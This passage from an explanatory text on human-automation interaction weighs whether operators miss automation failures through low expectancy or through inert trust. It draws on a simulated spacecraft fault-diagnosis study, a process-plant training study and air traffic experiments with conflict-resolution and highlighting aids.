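The aid had already missed at least two faults for every student before it gave the wrong diagnosis, yet about three-quarters of the students accepted that diagnosis. About 80% of those who accepted it had not opened all the readings that would have exposed the error. During earlier faults, they had opened 49% of the relevant readings, compared with 89% for the students who rejected the diagnosis. Trust should matter most in commission errors, but even here most of the errors followed incomplete checks. The other 20% had opened all of those readings, but the later experiment with this simulation showed that students can open a reading without taking it in.

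Researchers later tested whether such training lasts. They trained 45 people for three and a half hours on a simulated process plant. The automation was fully reliable for some, missed faults for others and misdiagnosed faults for the rest. A week later, everyone faced both a miss and a misdiagnosis. People who had trained with misses were very likely to accept a wrong diagnosis from the automation. They may have learned to trust its diagnoses, which had always been right in training even though it sometimes missed faults.

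The three kinds of training also produced different levels of trust, but these differences disappeared during the test session. If they disappeared before the failures, something other than trust must have made people trained with misses so vulnerable to a wrong diagnosis. Trust could still have played a part if the failures themselves evened out the ratings.

### Why one warning worked and another didn't

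Instructions improved detection in the air traffic experiment, but most of the spacecraft students were unprepared for the first failure despite a warning. The warning may have helped somewhat, but its effect can't be measured without an unwarned group for comparison. It can't have done much for the eight students who missed the failure.

The spacecraft students heard that failures might occur, which is true of any machine and gives no reason to revise a low estimate. The air traffic participants were told how reliable to expect the automation to be, and for some of them this level varied over the session. A warning about a particular period is also easier to follow. An operator can check her gauges every few seconds for ten minutes while the automation is at risk of failing, but she can't keep that up for 100 minutes without neglecting her other work. Bowden and colleagues think operators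 in real workplaces probably form similar expectations about the circumstances in which their automation is less reliable.

The expectancy account can explain both results if a warning works only when it changes how likely a failure seems at that moment. The trust-inertia account easily explains the spacecraft result, because a sentence in a briefing shouldn't shift a settled attitude. It can explain the air traffic result only if the instructions shifted trust, and the ratings suggest that they did.

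### Making the evidence easier to see

An experimenter can also make the evidence easier to check or harder to overlook without changing people's expectations. In SEEV, operators look at evidence more when checking it takes less effort or when it is more salient, even if they still expect nothing to happen.

The earlier calculation of the best rate of looking gives a more exact prediction. If an operator looks at that rate, the share of failures she misses is proportional to the effort each look takes. A tool that halves that effort should therefore halve her misses, provided she had reason to look at all.

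An easier check could also help an operator whose trust changes slowly, because she could look more often. The operator who gave each high reading half its proper weight estimated only a 31% chance of failure after three looks. Six looks at half weight are equivalent to three at full weight, so they would raise her estimate to 98%. The easier check would help unless she gave the evidence almost no weight or the extra looks came too late.

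The accounts differ more about what happens after the operator looks at the evidence. If low expectancy is the only problem, an operator who has seen and understood the evidence should act about as quickly as someone doing the job by hand. If her trust in the automation is a cause, she should hesitate between seeing the evidence and acting on it, even if the evidence was easy to find.

In the air traffic experiment with 192 participants, some people had a somewhat similar tool, a simpler highlighting aid alongside the automation that resolved conflicts. In the version of this task that Griffiths and colleagues describe, the sector usually held about eight aircraft, which can form 28 pairs. Participants had to find pairs at the same altitude on converging paths and judge whether they would pass within five nautical miles of each other. The aid coloured all converging pairs at the same altitude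 red or purple, which shortened the search and drew the eye.

When only the resolver failed, people with working highlights caught the failure sooner, and their miss rate was 8 percentage points lower, as the expectancy account predicts. How much is left for trust to explain depends on the miss rate without highlights. If that rate was 10%, the highlights removed most of the misses, but if it was 50%, 42% of people still missed a highlighted conflict.

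Even then, they might not have been deferring to the resolver. The aid also highlighted near-misses, which the resolver correctly left alone. In the version used by Griffiths and colleagues, each half-hour session included six near-misses and ten conflicts. A person who had seen the resolver correctly leave several highlighted pairs alone had reason to think the next one was also a near-miss. To tell whether it was a conflict, they had to work out how far apart the aircraft would pass, and the highlights didn't help with that.

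The simpler aid made things worse when it failed together with the resolver, and either account could explain this. People may have stopped searching among uncoloured aircraft because every earlier conflict had been coloured, or they may have noticed a suspicious pair but trusted the missing colour to mean there was no conflict.

People who had only the highlights did worst, missing the failure 27 points more often than people whose two aids both failed. Trust alone doesn't easily explain this, because the people with two aids had more automation to defer to and had resolved fewer conflicts themselves. People with only highlights had to judge each coloured pair themselves, which may have left them less time to check the others. The people with two aids had a resolver to deal with the coloured conflicts, so they may have been freer to look elsewhere, but this is only a guess.

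When Griffiths and colleagues exposed people to six failures instead of one, those with highlights resolved the conflicts that the automation missed faster than those with the resolver. Speed and miss rates are different measures, but the contrast suggests that people rely on the highlights to find conflicts until they have seen the highlights fail. A designer who tested such an aid with repeated failures could conclude that it made operators quicker to step in, without learning how many of them missed the first failure.
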